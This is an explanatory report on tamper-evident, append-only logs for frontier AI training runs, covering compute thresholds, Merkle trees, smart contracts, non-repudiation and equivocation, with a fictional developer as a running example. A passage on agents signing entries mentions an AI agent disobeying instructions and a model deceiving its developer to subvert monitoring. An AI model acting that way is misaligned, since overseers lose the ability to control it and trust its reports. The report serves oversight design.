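# Tamper-evident logs of frontier AI training runs, and whether a smart contract can replace the auditor

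## What a training log records and who relies on it

A training run is the computation that produces or updates the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Frontier runs, which produce the largest and most capable models, use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Outsiders mainly want to know how much training compute a run used, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and how the model performed in tests, including tests for dangerous abilities. The developer reports both, and regulators, customers and rival states have few ways to check these reports.

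Watching a data centre from outside reveals little, because training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data (Shavit, 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*). Repeating the run would cost about as much as the original and would not reproduce its weights. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights because chips schedule their work in varying order and rounding makes a sum depend slightly on the order of addition. These differences compound over millions of steps, so an outsider who repeated the training and compared the weights could not tell an honest developer from a dishonest one. Scientific claims also rest at first on trust in whoever did the training, as Liu (2026) observes in *Training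 Witnesses*, so the difficulty extends well beyond frontier AI.

An append-only log is a partial remedy. The developer records facts about the run while it is under way, and although it can still alter its own files later, readers can detect any change or deletion. This gives some protection against what Shavit calls a "covert adversary", a developer that would gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant.

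### Compute thresholds and an example run

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). California's statute sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

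Both states count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original run, so a log that closes when the first run ends is not enough to determine whether a model falls under the law. California's legislature also told the state's Department of Technology to aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer" when it recommends changes to the current ones. An operation count meets that aim only if someone outside the company can check it.

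A fictional developer will serve as the example throughout. It runs 50,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, "useful" meaning operations that the training itself requires. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the total is

50,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 4×10^14 ≈ 1.56×10^26 operations.

Each day of training adds about 1.73×10^24 operations. The run passes the European threshold on day 6 and California's on day 58. The developer logs one entry a day, 90 in all. If the developer omitted the last 33 entries, the recorded total would be about 9.8×10^25, just under California's threshold.

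A regulator, a group of investors and a foreign government read the log. The regulator wants to know whether the run passed a legal threshold and what the safety tests found, and it may have enforcement powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers since 2 August 2026. The investors want to know whether the company bought the computation it described to them and whether the test scores it advertised are real.

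If the two countries have agreed on limits for large training runs, the foreign government is perhaps in the hardest position, because it cannot compel the developer to hand over documents and has no particular reason to believe the developer's home regulator. States have accepted intrusive checks in comparable circumstances. Shavit cites the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in return for certainty about American ones.

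These readers also give the developer conflicting incentives, because it may want to show the regulator a low compute total and the investors a high one.

### What an entry could hold

Software engineers already have lists of what to record. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists the identity and version of the datasets, the training code, the software environment, the main settings (such as learning rate and batch size), the type of chip, the start and end times, and fingerprints of the resulting files. A fingerprint is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The list suits a company that wants to know where a model came from before installing it, but it omits the number of chips and the number of operations, both of which a regulator needs to apply a compute threshold.

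Shavit's list starts from the rules a government might want to enforce. It includes total training compute, properties of the training data (whether it contains code for exploiting software flaws, for example), the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning, and the model's performance on agreed tests. A useful training log would draw on both lists. For the example developer, the entry for day 58 might look like this:

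| Field | Content on day 58 | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | 50,000 | Sealed |
| Operations that day | 1.73×10^24 | Open |
| Operations since day 1 | 1.002×10^26 | Open |
| Weights at end of day | Fingerprint of the saved file | Open |
| Training data used that day | Fingerprint of the data, in order | Open |
| Test results | Scores, test version and settings | Sealed until release |

Working systems of this kind exist on a small scale. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), an engineer submits a training job to a platform, which runs it and produces a signed record of the model, data and settings. A verifier can then check the signatures and fingerprints. The prototype handles classification and regression on tables and images, which are far smaller jobs than training a frontier language model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* concludes more generally that promising ways to vouch for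 the training step do not yet exist at frontier scale.

When an entry is made also matters. *SciCheck* (2026) has scientists post the full plan for a training run, including its dataset, architecture, settings and procedure, to a tamper-evident ledger before training starts. The ledger keeps every plan with its verdict, so scientists cannot quietly drop failures or rewrite a plan to suit the result. Exploratory work is exempt, which is sensible for checking a scientific result but would be harder for a regulator counting compute to accept, because exploratory runs use the same chips and can be large.

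### Hashes, signatures and commitments

The fingerprints in the table are hashes. A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer can therefore publish a single line of text to identify a file of weights that fills several disks.

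A signer uses a private key to create a digital signature on a message, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. If somebody alters the message afterwards, the check fails. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed that exact message, but not that the message is true.

The sealed fields require a commitment, a published value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The simplest method is to join the data to a long random number, hash the result and publish the hash. To open the commitment later, the developer discloses the data and the random number, and the reader recomputes the hash. Without the random number, a competitor could uncover a small piece of data, such as a chip count, by hashing every plausible value from one to a million and seeing which one matched.

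Commitments would fit California's law rather well. Under the statute in AGORA, a developer may redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. If the developer also published a commitment to the full document on the first day, a regulator who obtained that document in the fourth year could confirm that it was the original.

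### From a chain to a tree

Hashes can also link entries to one another. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the developer changes entry 20, its hash no longer matches the value in entry 21. Correcting entry 21 creates the same mismatch in entry 22, and so on to entry 90, the last in the log. Anyone who kept the original hash of entry 90 can detect the change. But a reader who has only that hash must process every entry from 20 to 90 to confirm that entry 20 belongs to the log.

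A Merkle tree cuts this work down. Take the first eight entries. The log software hashes each one, giving h1 to h8. It then hashes neighbouring values together in pairs, and repeats the step until one value, the root, remains:

```
                     root
                /            \
          h1234                h5678
         /     \              /     \
      h12       h34        h56       h78
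     /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The developer signs the root together with the number of entries and publishes the result as the log head, a short fingerprint of the whole log at that moment. Now suppose an investor holds entry 3 and the log head and wants to know whether the entry is in the log. The developer sends three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The investor then does the following:

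1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the root in the log head.

If the values match, entry 3 is in the tree. The three hashes form an inclusion proof. To forge one, the developer would have to find different data that produced the same hash somewhere along the path. The investor does not need to see the other seven entries, which may contain information the developer wants to keep private.

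Proofs grow slowly, since doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. A proof for the example log of 90 entries needs at most seven hashes, and one for a log of a million entries would need about twenty. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, relies on such trees. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives the exact rules. Under one rule that the sketch above leaves out, the software puts one prefix before an entry and a different prefix before a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off an internal value such as h34 as an entry. The tree also yields consistency proofs, which show that a later log head extends an earlier one.

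### Third parties, shared ledgers and smart contracts

Someone has to keep the log and hand out its heads. Laurie and colleagues say their mechanism could log any binary data, which presumably includes training records. They also concede that an operator can show different readers inconsistent views of the log, so users must treat each log as a trusted third party. A trusted third party is one that the others must rely on to follow the protocol, such as a notary, or a certificate authority that vouches for a website's key. If the example developer hosts its own log, readers must rely on the company they are trying to check. A government agency could host it instead, but the foreign government would then have much the same complaint.

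A shared ledger, such as a blockchain, spreads record-keeping across many operators. Each keeps a copy, and a fixed procedure determines which batch (or block) of signed transactions comes next. *How Do Smart Contracts Benefit Security Protocols?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) bases its analysis on two assumptions about such ledgers, both taken from earlier work on Bitcoin.

Persistence means that once one honest operator has a transaction buried more than k blocks deep, the other honest operators will accept it too. Liveness means that a transaction from an honest account holder reaches that depth within a bounded time δ. Each may fail only with negligible probability. More exactly, the chance that the share of operators accepting the transaction is no higher than a threshold ε (50 percent, say) must satisfy

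Pr[accepting operators / all operators ≤ ε] ≤ negl(λ),

where λ is the security parameter, roughly the strength of the cryptography, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ.

Suppose the example developer posts its log head for day 58. Persistence means that the regulator and the foreign government will find the same head there, even if they read it from different honest operators. Liveness means that the developer cannot plausibly blame the ledger if the head is still missing after a week, provided δ is much shorter than that. Both properties are assumptions about the operators' conduct, and they can fail if enough operators collude. Li and colleagues describe the combined effect as a ledger that accepts only authentic transactions and makes them permanent. In this narrow sense, a false operation count is authentic if the developer has properly signed it, and the ledger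 will preserve it just as it would a true one.

A smart contract is a program that runs on a shared ledger, holds data or money, and follows fixed rules. The term comes from Nick Szabo, who proposed in the 1990s that parties could write the clauses of an agreement as self-executing code. Ethereum was the first practical platform for smart contracts. Li and colleagues model a smart contract as a state machine, in which a fixed function computes the next state from the current state and an incoming transaction. Each of the ledger's operators verifies the new state.

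For the example log, the contract's state could be the latest log head and the number of days logged. The contract would accept a new head only with the developer's signature. A contract runs only when it receives a transaction, so if a deadline passed with no new head, it would mark the day as missed when the next transaction arrived. Anyone can read everything in the contract, which is another reason for the developer to post commitments and keep the underlying data elsewhere.

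Li and colleagues examined two uses of a smart contract. In one, it assists an existing third party. Users send the contract requests to cancel their certificates, and it checks the requests and passes the valid ones to the certificate authority. In the other, it replaces the third party, a "key curator" that maintains a register of users' public keys. The curator's job involves only data that users have submitted. An auditor, a person or firm that examines a developer and gives an opinion, also has to look at things that nobody has put on the ledger.

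### Three properties of a trustworthy record

The same paper supplies the three properties against which to measure a training log. Li and colleagues define them for encryption protocols; restated for a log, they are:

- **Non-repudiation:** a party cannot successfully deny having made a statement.
- **Non-equivocation:** a party cannot show conflicting histories to different readers without their being able to find out.
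- **Non-frameability:** nobody can produce valid proof of misbehaviour against a party that behaved honestly.

In the example, non-repudiation would stop the developer from denying that it made the entry for day 58. A wider version would also stop the regulator from denying that it received the entry, but Li and colleagues define and prove the property only for the party that sends a transaction. Non-equivocation would stop the developer from showing the regulator a total of 9×10^25 and the investors 1.56×10^26. Non-frameability would protect the developer, for instance against a rival who forges an entry in its name.

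Li and colleagues prove these properties by assuming a robust ledger and, for non-frameability, signatures that nobody can forge. The proofs do not depend on what the signer wrote or on coverage, meaning whether every run and test appears in the log. If the example developer recorded 10^24 operations a day when its chips had performed 1.73×10^24, its final logged total would be 9×10^25, below California's threshold, and the log could still have all three properties.

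## Non-repudiation, or proving who made and who received an entry

Even a false operation count has some value to a regulator if the developer cannot later disown it, because the regulator can hold the company to it. ISO/IEC (2020) describes non-repudiation as a service that generates, keeps and verifies evidence about a claimed event to settle disputes over whether it happened. Kremer, Markowitch and Zhou (2002), in *An Intensive Survey of Fair Non-repudiation Protocols*, distinguish evidence of origin, which goes to the recipient, from evidence of receipt, which goes to the sender, so each party holds proof about the other. Bella and Paulson, in *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*, say this proof should be sufficient to present to a judge.

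The standard also lists services for messages that pass through a delivery agent. Evidence of submission shows that the agent accepted the message from the sender, and evidence of transport shows that the agent delivered it to the recipient. A sender can have evidence of submission without evidence of transport. A separate service, non-repudiation of delivery, guards against a recipient falsely denying that they received the message.

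ISO/IEC add that non-repudiation exists only within a clearly defined security policy and legal environment. They also exclude dispute arbitration from the scope of the series, so the cryptography provides evidence but someone else has to decide the dispute.

### The game and its proof

Li and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which a user cannot deny having executed a function in a smart contract. They express it as a game that an adversary tries to win. Without the encryption steps, which a log does not need, the game runs as follows:

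1. The developer signs an entry with its private key sk to make a transaction: Tx ← Sign(sk, metadata, aux).
2. The contract c processes the transaction and moves from its old state s₀ to a new state s: s ← ChainOpt(c, s₀, Tx).
3. The adversary, who may be the developer itself, queries the ledger and tries to obtain a different transaction Tx* with a state s*.
4. The adversary wins if s* = s, Tx* ≠ Tx, the ledger had not already returned Tx* in an earlier answer, and the validity check Inspect(Tx*) comes out true.

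A protocol has the property if, for every adversary with a realistic amount of computing time,

Pr[adversary wins] < negl(λ).

In the example, the contract's state after day 58 consists of the log head and the number 58. If the developer could make the ledger return another valid transaction as the source of that state, such as one from a week later, it could deny having made the original.

The definition suits a contract only if each state can result from just one transaction. If the contract stored only "up to date" or "late", it would return to the same state many times, and several valid transactions would fit that state even without tampering. Storing the day number and the log head avoids this problem.

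Li and colleagues give a short proof. They argue that if an attacker could remove or change the transaction, the same method would break persistence, the assumption that honest operators keep what one of them has accepted. The chance of breaking persistence is negligible, so the chance of winning the game is too. For the details, they refer to a case in their proof of non-equivocation, where an invalid state could appear only if some operators' copies of the contract had changed.

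The contract itself adds almost nothing to non-repudiation, which comes from the ledger. If the developer posted the same signed entry to the ledger without a contract, persistence would protect it equally well. If the developer ran the contract on a ledger and controlled most of its operators, persistence could fail, and non-repudiation would fail with it. A contract can still help by rejecting entries that have the wrong signature or arrive out of order.

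The theorem also does not assume that signatures are unforgeable, yet a developer that can plausibly blame a forger or a key thief can deny an entry no matter how well the ledger has preserved it. The "user" in the game is a key pair, and nothing in the model connects the key to a company. The model does not cover receipt of entries.

A signature gives a good deal of protection even without a ledger. If the regulator saved the signed entry for day 58, it can show that entry to a court even if the log is later altered or lost. A ledger also records the entry's place in a sequence and keeps a copy in case the regulator did not save one.

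### Why posting an entry does not prove receipt

A sender's signature cannot show that the message arrived, because the sender makes it before anyone else has seen the message. Evidence of receipt has to come from the recipient, usually as a signature on the message's hash, or from a delivery agent that both sides accept. A regulator that signs for a report before receiving it may never get the report, but if it can read the report first, it can then refuse to sign.

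Zieglmeier (2023) argues in *Appending Data to Blockchain is not Sufficient for Non-repudiation of Receipt* that posting data to a public ledger does not prove that the recipient received it. Several designs rely on posting as proof because anyone can read the ledger, but this also means that the sender must encrypt confidential data before posting it and deliver the key separately. The recipient can then deny having received the key, so the sender still cannot prove receipt.

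When the data may be public, the recipient can deny receiving it by claiming that its computer, connection or power failed. Defenders of the ledger reply that the recipient could download the data later. Zieglmeier answers that this assumes a duty to keep trying, which nobody can enforce because a malicious sender could post illegal material and the duty would then force the recipient to possess it.

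The argument about confidential data is hard to fault. The argument about public data is weaker when the recipient is a regulator, because a legislature can require an agency to check a ledger every day and can make an entry legally count as received after 24 hours. The sender would then need to prove only that the entry was available, even if a power cut had kept the agency from reading it.

Older protocols rely on a similar convention. Bella and Paulson used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify a protocol by Jianying Zhou and Dieter Gollmann. In that protocol, the sender sends an encrypted message, the recipient signs for it, and the sender gives the key to a trusted third party, which publishes it for both to fetch. A recipient could claim to have been offline here too, but the evidence is still valid because the parties agree in advance that publishing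 the key counts as delivering it.

### The limit on fair exchange

Swapping a report for a receipt is an example of fair exchange, in which either both sides get what they were promised or neither gets anything of value. Two parties who distrust each other cannot guarantee this by themselves. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that no solution exists without an identified process that every participant can trust beforehand. Their proof assumes a synchronous network, where messages arrive within known times, so the impossibility does not come from network delays.

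When two parties exchange items, each message adds only to what its recipient holds, so at some point one side has everything it needs while the other does not, and the first side can stop there. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give the example of two anonymous parties who want to reveal their identities simultaneously. A third party can collect both signed identity cards and then forward them, but both sides have to trust it to do so honestly.

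*Efficient non-repudiation protocol* (Zhou and Gollmann, 1997) describes a protocol that involves that third party only when one side cannot obtain the evidence it expected. With this protocol, a regulator and a developer could exchange thousands of routine entries directly and call on the third party perhaps once a year.

Another approach accepts a small risk of unfairness. Zieglmeier, Loyola Daiqui and Pretschner (2023), in *Decentralized Inverse Transparency With Blockchain*, adapted a protocol that needs no third party for a system that records who has used employees' data. Applied to an incident report, it would work like this:

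1. The developer sends the encrypted report, and the regulator signs for it.
2. The developer secretly picks a number of steps, n.
3. In each step before the last, it sends a random value the same size as the key, and the regulator signs for that value.
4. In step n it sends the real key, which the regulator signs for in the same way.
5. The developer stops, and the silence tells the regulator that it now has the key.

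The regulator must sign for each value faster than it could test that value by decrypting the report. If the developer picks n at random from 1 to 1,000, with each value equally likely, a regulator that stops early and hopes it has the key has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The scheme is less convincing when the regulator serves a notice on the example developer, because the developer owns 50,000 chips and decryption would have to be slow even if it could divide the work among them.

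Zieglmeier prefers a smart contract as the intermediary, and calls it a weaker kind of trusted third party because its behaviour is fixed and open to inspection. This is consistent with the impossibility result, because the participants still have to trust the ledger and the contract's code beforehand. Smart contracts are less suited to confidential reports. Li (2022), in *Design and Evaluation of Blockchain-Based Security Protocols*, concludes that ordinary contracts cannot replace a third party that keeps secrets, because everyone can read a contract's state.

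### A disputed filing in New York

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. The reports go to DIGIT, an office within the Department of Financial Services. DIGIT has already opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

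Suppose the example developer determines at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that an incident has occurred. It has until 9 a.m. on Thursday. The company says it filed its report at 5 p.m. on Wednesday, in hour 56, and the office says that nothing arrived. Either side may be lying, or the filing system may have failed. The outcome depends on what the developer kept:

| Developer's evidence | What it supports | What the office can still argue |
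|---|---|---|
| Its own signed copy | The company signed this text | The company wrote it after the deadline |
| An independent time stamp on the copy | The text existed by hour 56 | The company never sent it |
| A commitment on a public ledger | The company had fixed the text by then | A hash is not a report |
| A delivery agent's record of submission | The company handed the report over | The agent never passed it on |
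| The office's signed receipt, with the report's hash and the time | The office received this text | Very little |

Posting the whole report on a ledger would be a poor solution. The act exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and lets the office consider trade secrets and security before sharing them with other agencies. Zieglmeier's argument about confidential data therefore applies.

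The act requires the office to set up a reporting mechanism and review developers' reports, but its provisions on the mechanism and the deadline do not require a receipt. They also do not specify whether a developer has "reported" an incident when it sends the report or only when the report arrives. If sending is enough, the developer needs only evidence of submission. The office could settle both points by announcing that its portal will return a signed receipt and that a filing without one is incomplete. The developer in the example would then have known by Wednesday evening that something was wrong, with more than half a day left to submit the report another way.

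A receipt from the portal would be enough for most filings. Two states exchanging notices under a treaty might want stronger proof. The sender could deliver the encrypted notice privately, have the recipient sign for it, and then post the key on a ledger. Outsiders could read the key, but they could open the notice only if they also obtained the encrypted copy. Zieglmeier objects that the recipient can still deny having seen the key. The two states would have to agree beforehand that posting the key counts as delivery.

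None of this evidence settles when the 72 hours began, and the log might count against the developer. If a signed entry from the previous Friday records a test result that already pointed to the incident, the office could argue that the company knew enough then and that its Wednesday report was two days late.

### Who stands behind the key

A valid signature shows which key signed an entry, but in a large company it can be unclear who is answerable for that entry.

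If twelve engineers can use the same key, a signature shows that one of them, or someone who obtained the key, made the entry. For an outside reader this may be good enough. The European Union's regulation on electronic identification and trust services (eIDAS) provides for electronic seals, the company equivalent of a personal signature. An advanced seal must identify its creator, and the creator must be able to use the sealing data under its own control "with a high level of confidence". The company can thus be the author of an entry without anyone naming an engineer. But control becomes harder to show as more people hold the key. If the responsible engineer also signed the entry personally, the company would know whom to ask about it.

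If an AI agent uses the developer's seal to file the entry for day 58, the natural reading is that the developer filed it. In Li and colleagues' model, the user is whoever holds the key, whether a person or a program. The European requirements for advanced seals do not mention a person taking part in each signing.

The developer might answer that the agent had disobeyed its instructions and that the seal was therefore outside its control. In New York, that defence might require the developer to report a critical safety incident. The act's definition of such an incident includes a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer could more plausibly accept the signature as its own and dispute fault, because the act's ban on materially false statements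 about catastrophic risk exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A court would have to decide whether it is reasonable to let an agent sign unchecked entries.

A developer could avoid much of this trouble by giving each agent its own key and a mandate signed by the company. The mandate might let the agent file daily operation counts until the run ends, but not test results. European law may eventually offer a standard form for such mandates. The European Commission proposed digital wallets for businesses on 19 November 2025, and a paper from the Council of the EU lists managing representation rights and mandates digitally among their functions. Whether a program could hold such a mandate is a separate legal question.

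New York's act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A parent company that orders a run and the subsidiary that carries it out could both fit this definition. The act combines affiliates' revenue to determine whether a developer is large, but the definition does not make one affiliate's statement count as another's. If only the subsidiary or a cloud provider signs an entry, the parent can truthfully say it did not make it.

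When a developer uses a cloud provider, the signing key determines whose statement a log entry is. eIDAS allows a qualified provider, one that has passed official checks and is under government supervision, to manage a customer's signing keys, and signatures made this way are still the customer's. If the cloud provider signs with its own key, the entry is the provider's statement about the run. That may be more useful to the regulator as independent evidence of how many chips were running, but it does not bind the developer. The simplest remedy is for the developer and the provider to both sign, each in a stated role.

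Readers also need a reliable way to learn which keys belong to which company. New York already requires large developers to file their ownership details and name three contacts who will answer the office's inquiries (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). Adding a developer's public keys to that filing would make it much harder for the developer to later deny that a key was its own.

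### What a court would presume

eIDAS gives electronic records two levels of protection. A court may not reject a record solely because it is electronic or because the service behind it lacks qualified status. Records from a qualified service also enjoy a presumption, so the party that disputes them has to produce evidence against them. The content of the presumption depends on the service:

| Qualified service | What the law presumes |
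|---|---|
| Electronic ledger | The order of the records and their integrity |
| Electronic seal | The integrity of the data and its origin |
| Electronic time stamp | The date and time, and the integrity of the data |
| Registered delivery | Integrity, the sender, receipt by the addressee, and the times of sending and receipt |

Under the ledger rule, the entry for day 58 is presumed to come after the entry for day 57, and both are presumed to be unaltered. A presumption that the developer made an entry at 5 p.m. on a particular Wednesday would require a qualified time stamp. A qualified ledger must also establish the origin of its records, but the ledger presumption does not cover origin, so a careful developer would add a qualified seal. Of the four services, only registered delivery comes with a presumption of receipt, and it depends on a trusted provider that identifies the addressee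 before delivery.

None of these presumptions covers whether a record is true. A court will presume that a false operation count is unaltered and in its proper place, and the regulator has to prove by other means that the count is wrong.

Only qualified providers may create and manage a qualified ledger. A public blockchain with anonymous operators is unlikely to meet that condition, so its records would be admissible but would not benefit from the presumption. The ledger that best fits Li and colleagues' model has many independent operators and no central authority, so it is likely to carry less weight in a European court than one run by a single supervised company. These rules do not bind a court in New York, where the developer in the example would have to persuade the judge that its time stamps and receipts are reliable.

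## Non-equivocation, or showing every reader the same history

Suppose the example developer keeps two logs of the same run. The regulator's log contains the false figure of 10^24 operations a day and ends at a total of 9×10^25, while the investors' log contains the true figures and ends at 1.56×10^26. The developer has signed every entry in both logs, so it cannot deny writing any of them, and it never alters an entry after writing it. A reader who sees only one of the logs will find nothing wrong with it.

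Computer scientists call this equivocation. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) traces the term to earlier work by Chun and colleagues, who used it for a faulty machine that lies in different ways to different clients or servers. Under the paper's more exact definition, a process equivocates if it sends different messages to different recipients in a round when the protocol told it to send them all the same one. In a log, the number of entries corresponds to the round, so the developer equivocates if it signs two log heads that both cover 90 entries but have different roots.

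### The game on a shared ledger

One way to prevent this is to put the log heads on a ledger that everyone reads. Li and colleagues define non-equivocation with a game much like the one they use for non-repudiation, except that the adversary looks for a second state instead of a second transaction. As before, the developer signs a transaction Tx, and the contract processes it and moves to state s. The adversary then asks the ledger which state Tx produced and tries to obtain a different answer, s*. It wins if s* ≠ s, the ledger had not already returned s*, and the validity check Inspect(Tx) is true.

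As before, the adversary's chance of winning must be negligible. To win in the example, the developer would have to post one head for day 90 and get the ledger to give the regulator a different one for the same transaction.

Li and colleagues prove that this cannot happen on a robust ledger by going through the four possible combinations:

| True state s | False state s* | Assumption that would have failed |
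|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Not accepted | Liveness |
| Not accepted | Accepted | Persistence |
| Not accepted | Not accepted | Liveness |
| Accepted | Accepted | Persistence |

Operators could accept a false state only if someone had changed the contract's code on their machines. That would violate persistence, because honest operators had already accepted the original code. If they didn't accept the true state within the time bound δ, that would violate liveness.

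The top row is the weak point of the proof. Li and colleagues argue that the operators will discard s* within δ, but their definition of liveness covers only whether honest transactions are accepted. One dishonest operator can still give a reader a false state, even when the ledger itself is correct. Their model lets users read from any operator, so the regulator should query several of them or keep its own copy of the ledger.

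The game also concerns the result of a single transaction. A developer could send the low figures to one contract and the high figures to another and still lose the game, because each transaction would have only one result. Both contracts would be public, but the regulator would have to know that the second one existed to notice the discrepancy.

### Heads and consistency proofs

Certificate Transparency deals with equivocation without a shared ledger. It was a response to incidents like one in 2011, when an intruder obtained a valid certificate for google.com from the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and may have used it for weeks before anyone noticed. *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (Dowling, Günther and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with a case from September 2015, when the logs were already running and Google employees took only three days to find certificates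 that nobody at Google had requested for two of its subdomains.

The operator of such a log regularly signs a new head. A reader who kept an old head can ask for a consistency proof, which is a short list of hashes. Take the eight-entry tree from the first section, and suppose that the regulator saved the head for day 6, when the run passed the European threshold. At that point the tree had six entries, and its root was the hash of h1234 and h56. On day 8 the developer sends a new head and three hashes: h1234, h56 and h78. The regulator then does the following:

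1. Hash h1234 with h56 and compare the result with the root from day 6.
2. Hash h56 with h78 to get h5678.
3. Hash h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the root from day 8.

If both comparisons succeed, the first six entries are the same in both trees, because the regulator used the same h1234 and h56 to compute both roots. If the developer had changed entry 4 on day 7, the new tree would contain a different h1234. The comparison would then fail in step 3 if the regulator used the old value, and in step 1 if it used the new one.

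These proofs are small. Under Laurie and colleagues' rules, the number of hashes in a proof is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up, plus one. For the full log of 90 entries, the maximum is eight hashes, or 256 bytes with SHA-256.

A consistency proof connects two heads from the same version of the log. The developer with two logs can therefore give the regulator 90 heads from one log and the investors 90 from the other, with valid proofs between the heads in each set.

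### What hashing proves about the operator

Dowling and colleagues worked out exactly what the mathematics guarantees against a dishonest operator. They define three properties:

| Property | What the operator cannot do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| entry-coll | Present two different lists of entries for one head | Give the regulator low figures and the investors high ones under the same head |
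| proof-coll | Present a list of entries for a head, and also a valid inclusion proof for an entry that is not on the list | Give the regulator all 90 entries, then prove to an investor that the same head covers a different entry for day 58 |
| entry-cons | Link two heads with a valid consistency proof when the earlier list is not the beginning of the later one | Rewrite day 20 between the head for day 58 and the head for day 90 |

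All three properties hold as long as nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. For each property, Dowling and colleagues show how to turn a successful cheat into such a pair. If two different lists have the same root, for example, comparing their trees level by level from the root will reveal different inputs that produced the same hash. The proofs do not need unforgeable signatures, and the dishonest operator may choose its own keys. A fourth property, which protects an honest operator from false accusations, does need unforgeable signatures. The proofs also drop Crosby's earlier assumption that each root came from a real list of entries, since a dishonest operator could make up a root.

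The developer with two logs violates none of these properties, because it signs two heads for day 90 and never tries to link them. Dowling and colleagues cover this case by assuming that readers share all the heads they receive, "even if this may take a while in practice". That assumption is reasonable for a proof about hashing, but for a training log, sharing the heads is the hardest part, and the assumption leaves it to the readers.

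### Comparing heads

If the regulator and an investor each hold a signed head for 90 entries, they only have to compare the two roots, which are short strings. If the roots differ, the two signed heads prove to anyone that the developer equivocated.

The comparison is a little harder if the regulator's latest head is from day 58 and the investor's is from day 90. They can ask the developer for a consistency proof. The developer will be unable to produce one, but it may blame a technical fault. If the investor has all 90 entries, the investor can hash the first 58 and check the result against the regulator's head without the developer's help.

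A developer might also wait before splitting the log. Suppose it gives both readers true figures for the first 20 days, a total of 3.46×10^25 operations. It must then record about 7.9×10^23 operations in the regulator's log on each of the remaining 70 days to end that log at 9×10^25. A comparison on day 20 would find matching roots, but once the versions diverge, a single comparison on any later day will expose the split because the roots will never match again.

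Dowling and colleagues describe three ways for Certificate Transparency's readers to share what they have seen. Browsers can return the log's signed promises to the website that supplied them, so that the site's real owner may learn of a forged certificate. Browsers and log checkers can pool heads through web servers. A browser can also send everything to one trusted checker, but the checker then learns which sites the user visits. Heads also pose a privacy risk, because an operator could give each browser a unique head and use it to recognise that browser later. Logs may therefore issue new heads only at a limited rate.

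A training log with one head a day and a few dozen readers avoids most of these complications, but the readers may not want to talk to one another.

Comparison also detects equivocation only after it has happened. *Accountable Bulletin Boards*, by Graf, Küsters and colleagues, distinguishes preventing a violation from holding someone accountable for it. Prevention makes a violation impossible as long as certain assumptions hold, such as an honest majority of operators. Accountability allows violations but ensures that they leave evidence against at least one culprit and never against an honest party. Graf and colleagues built a public bulletin board that is accountable in this sense without trusting any of its operators or assuming that the network delivers every message. Its underlying ledger software handled up to 500 items a second, far more than a training log needs.

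They acknowledge that accountability may fail if the penalties are too small to deter anyone. This is a concern here because the developer may gain or lose billions depending on the figure it shows investors. Someone would have to set a penalty large enough to deter it, perhaps a deposit that the developer loses if two conflicting heads turn up.

### Countersigning

Countersigning makes equivocation much harder without requiring readers to contact each other. A countersigner is an independent party that remembers the last head it signed for a log. When the developer submits a new head, the countersigner checks a consistency proof from the old head to the new one and signs it. The *tlog cosignature* specification defines this signature as a statement that the countersigner verified the head's consistency. Readers accept a head only if enough countersigners have signed it.

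Suppose there are ten countersigners and every reader requires seven signatures. Two conflicting heads for day 90 would need 14 signatures, so at least four countersigners would have to sign both. An honest countersigner will sign only one, so the developer needs at least four dishonest countersigners to show readers conflicting heads. In general, if readers require m signatures out of n, two conflicting heads share at least 2m − n signers.

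A higher requirement protects better against dishonesty but makes it easier for absent countersigners to hold up the log:

| Signatures required out of 10 | Signers that two conflicting heads must share | Dishonest countersigners tolerated | Absent countersigners tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

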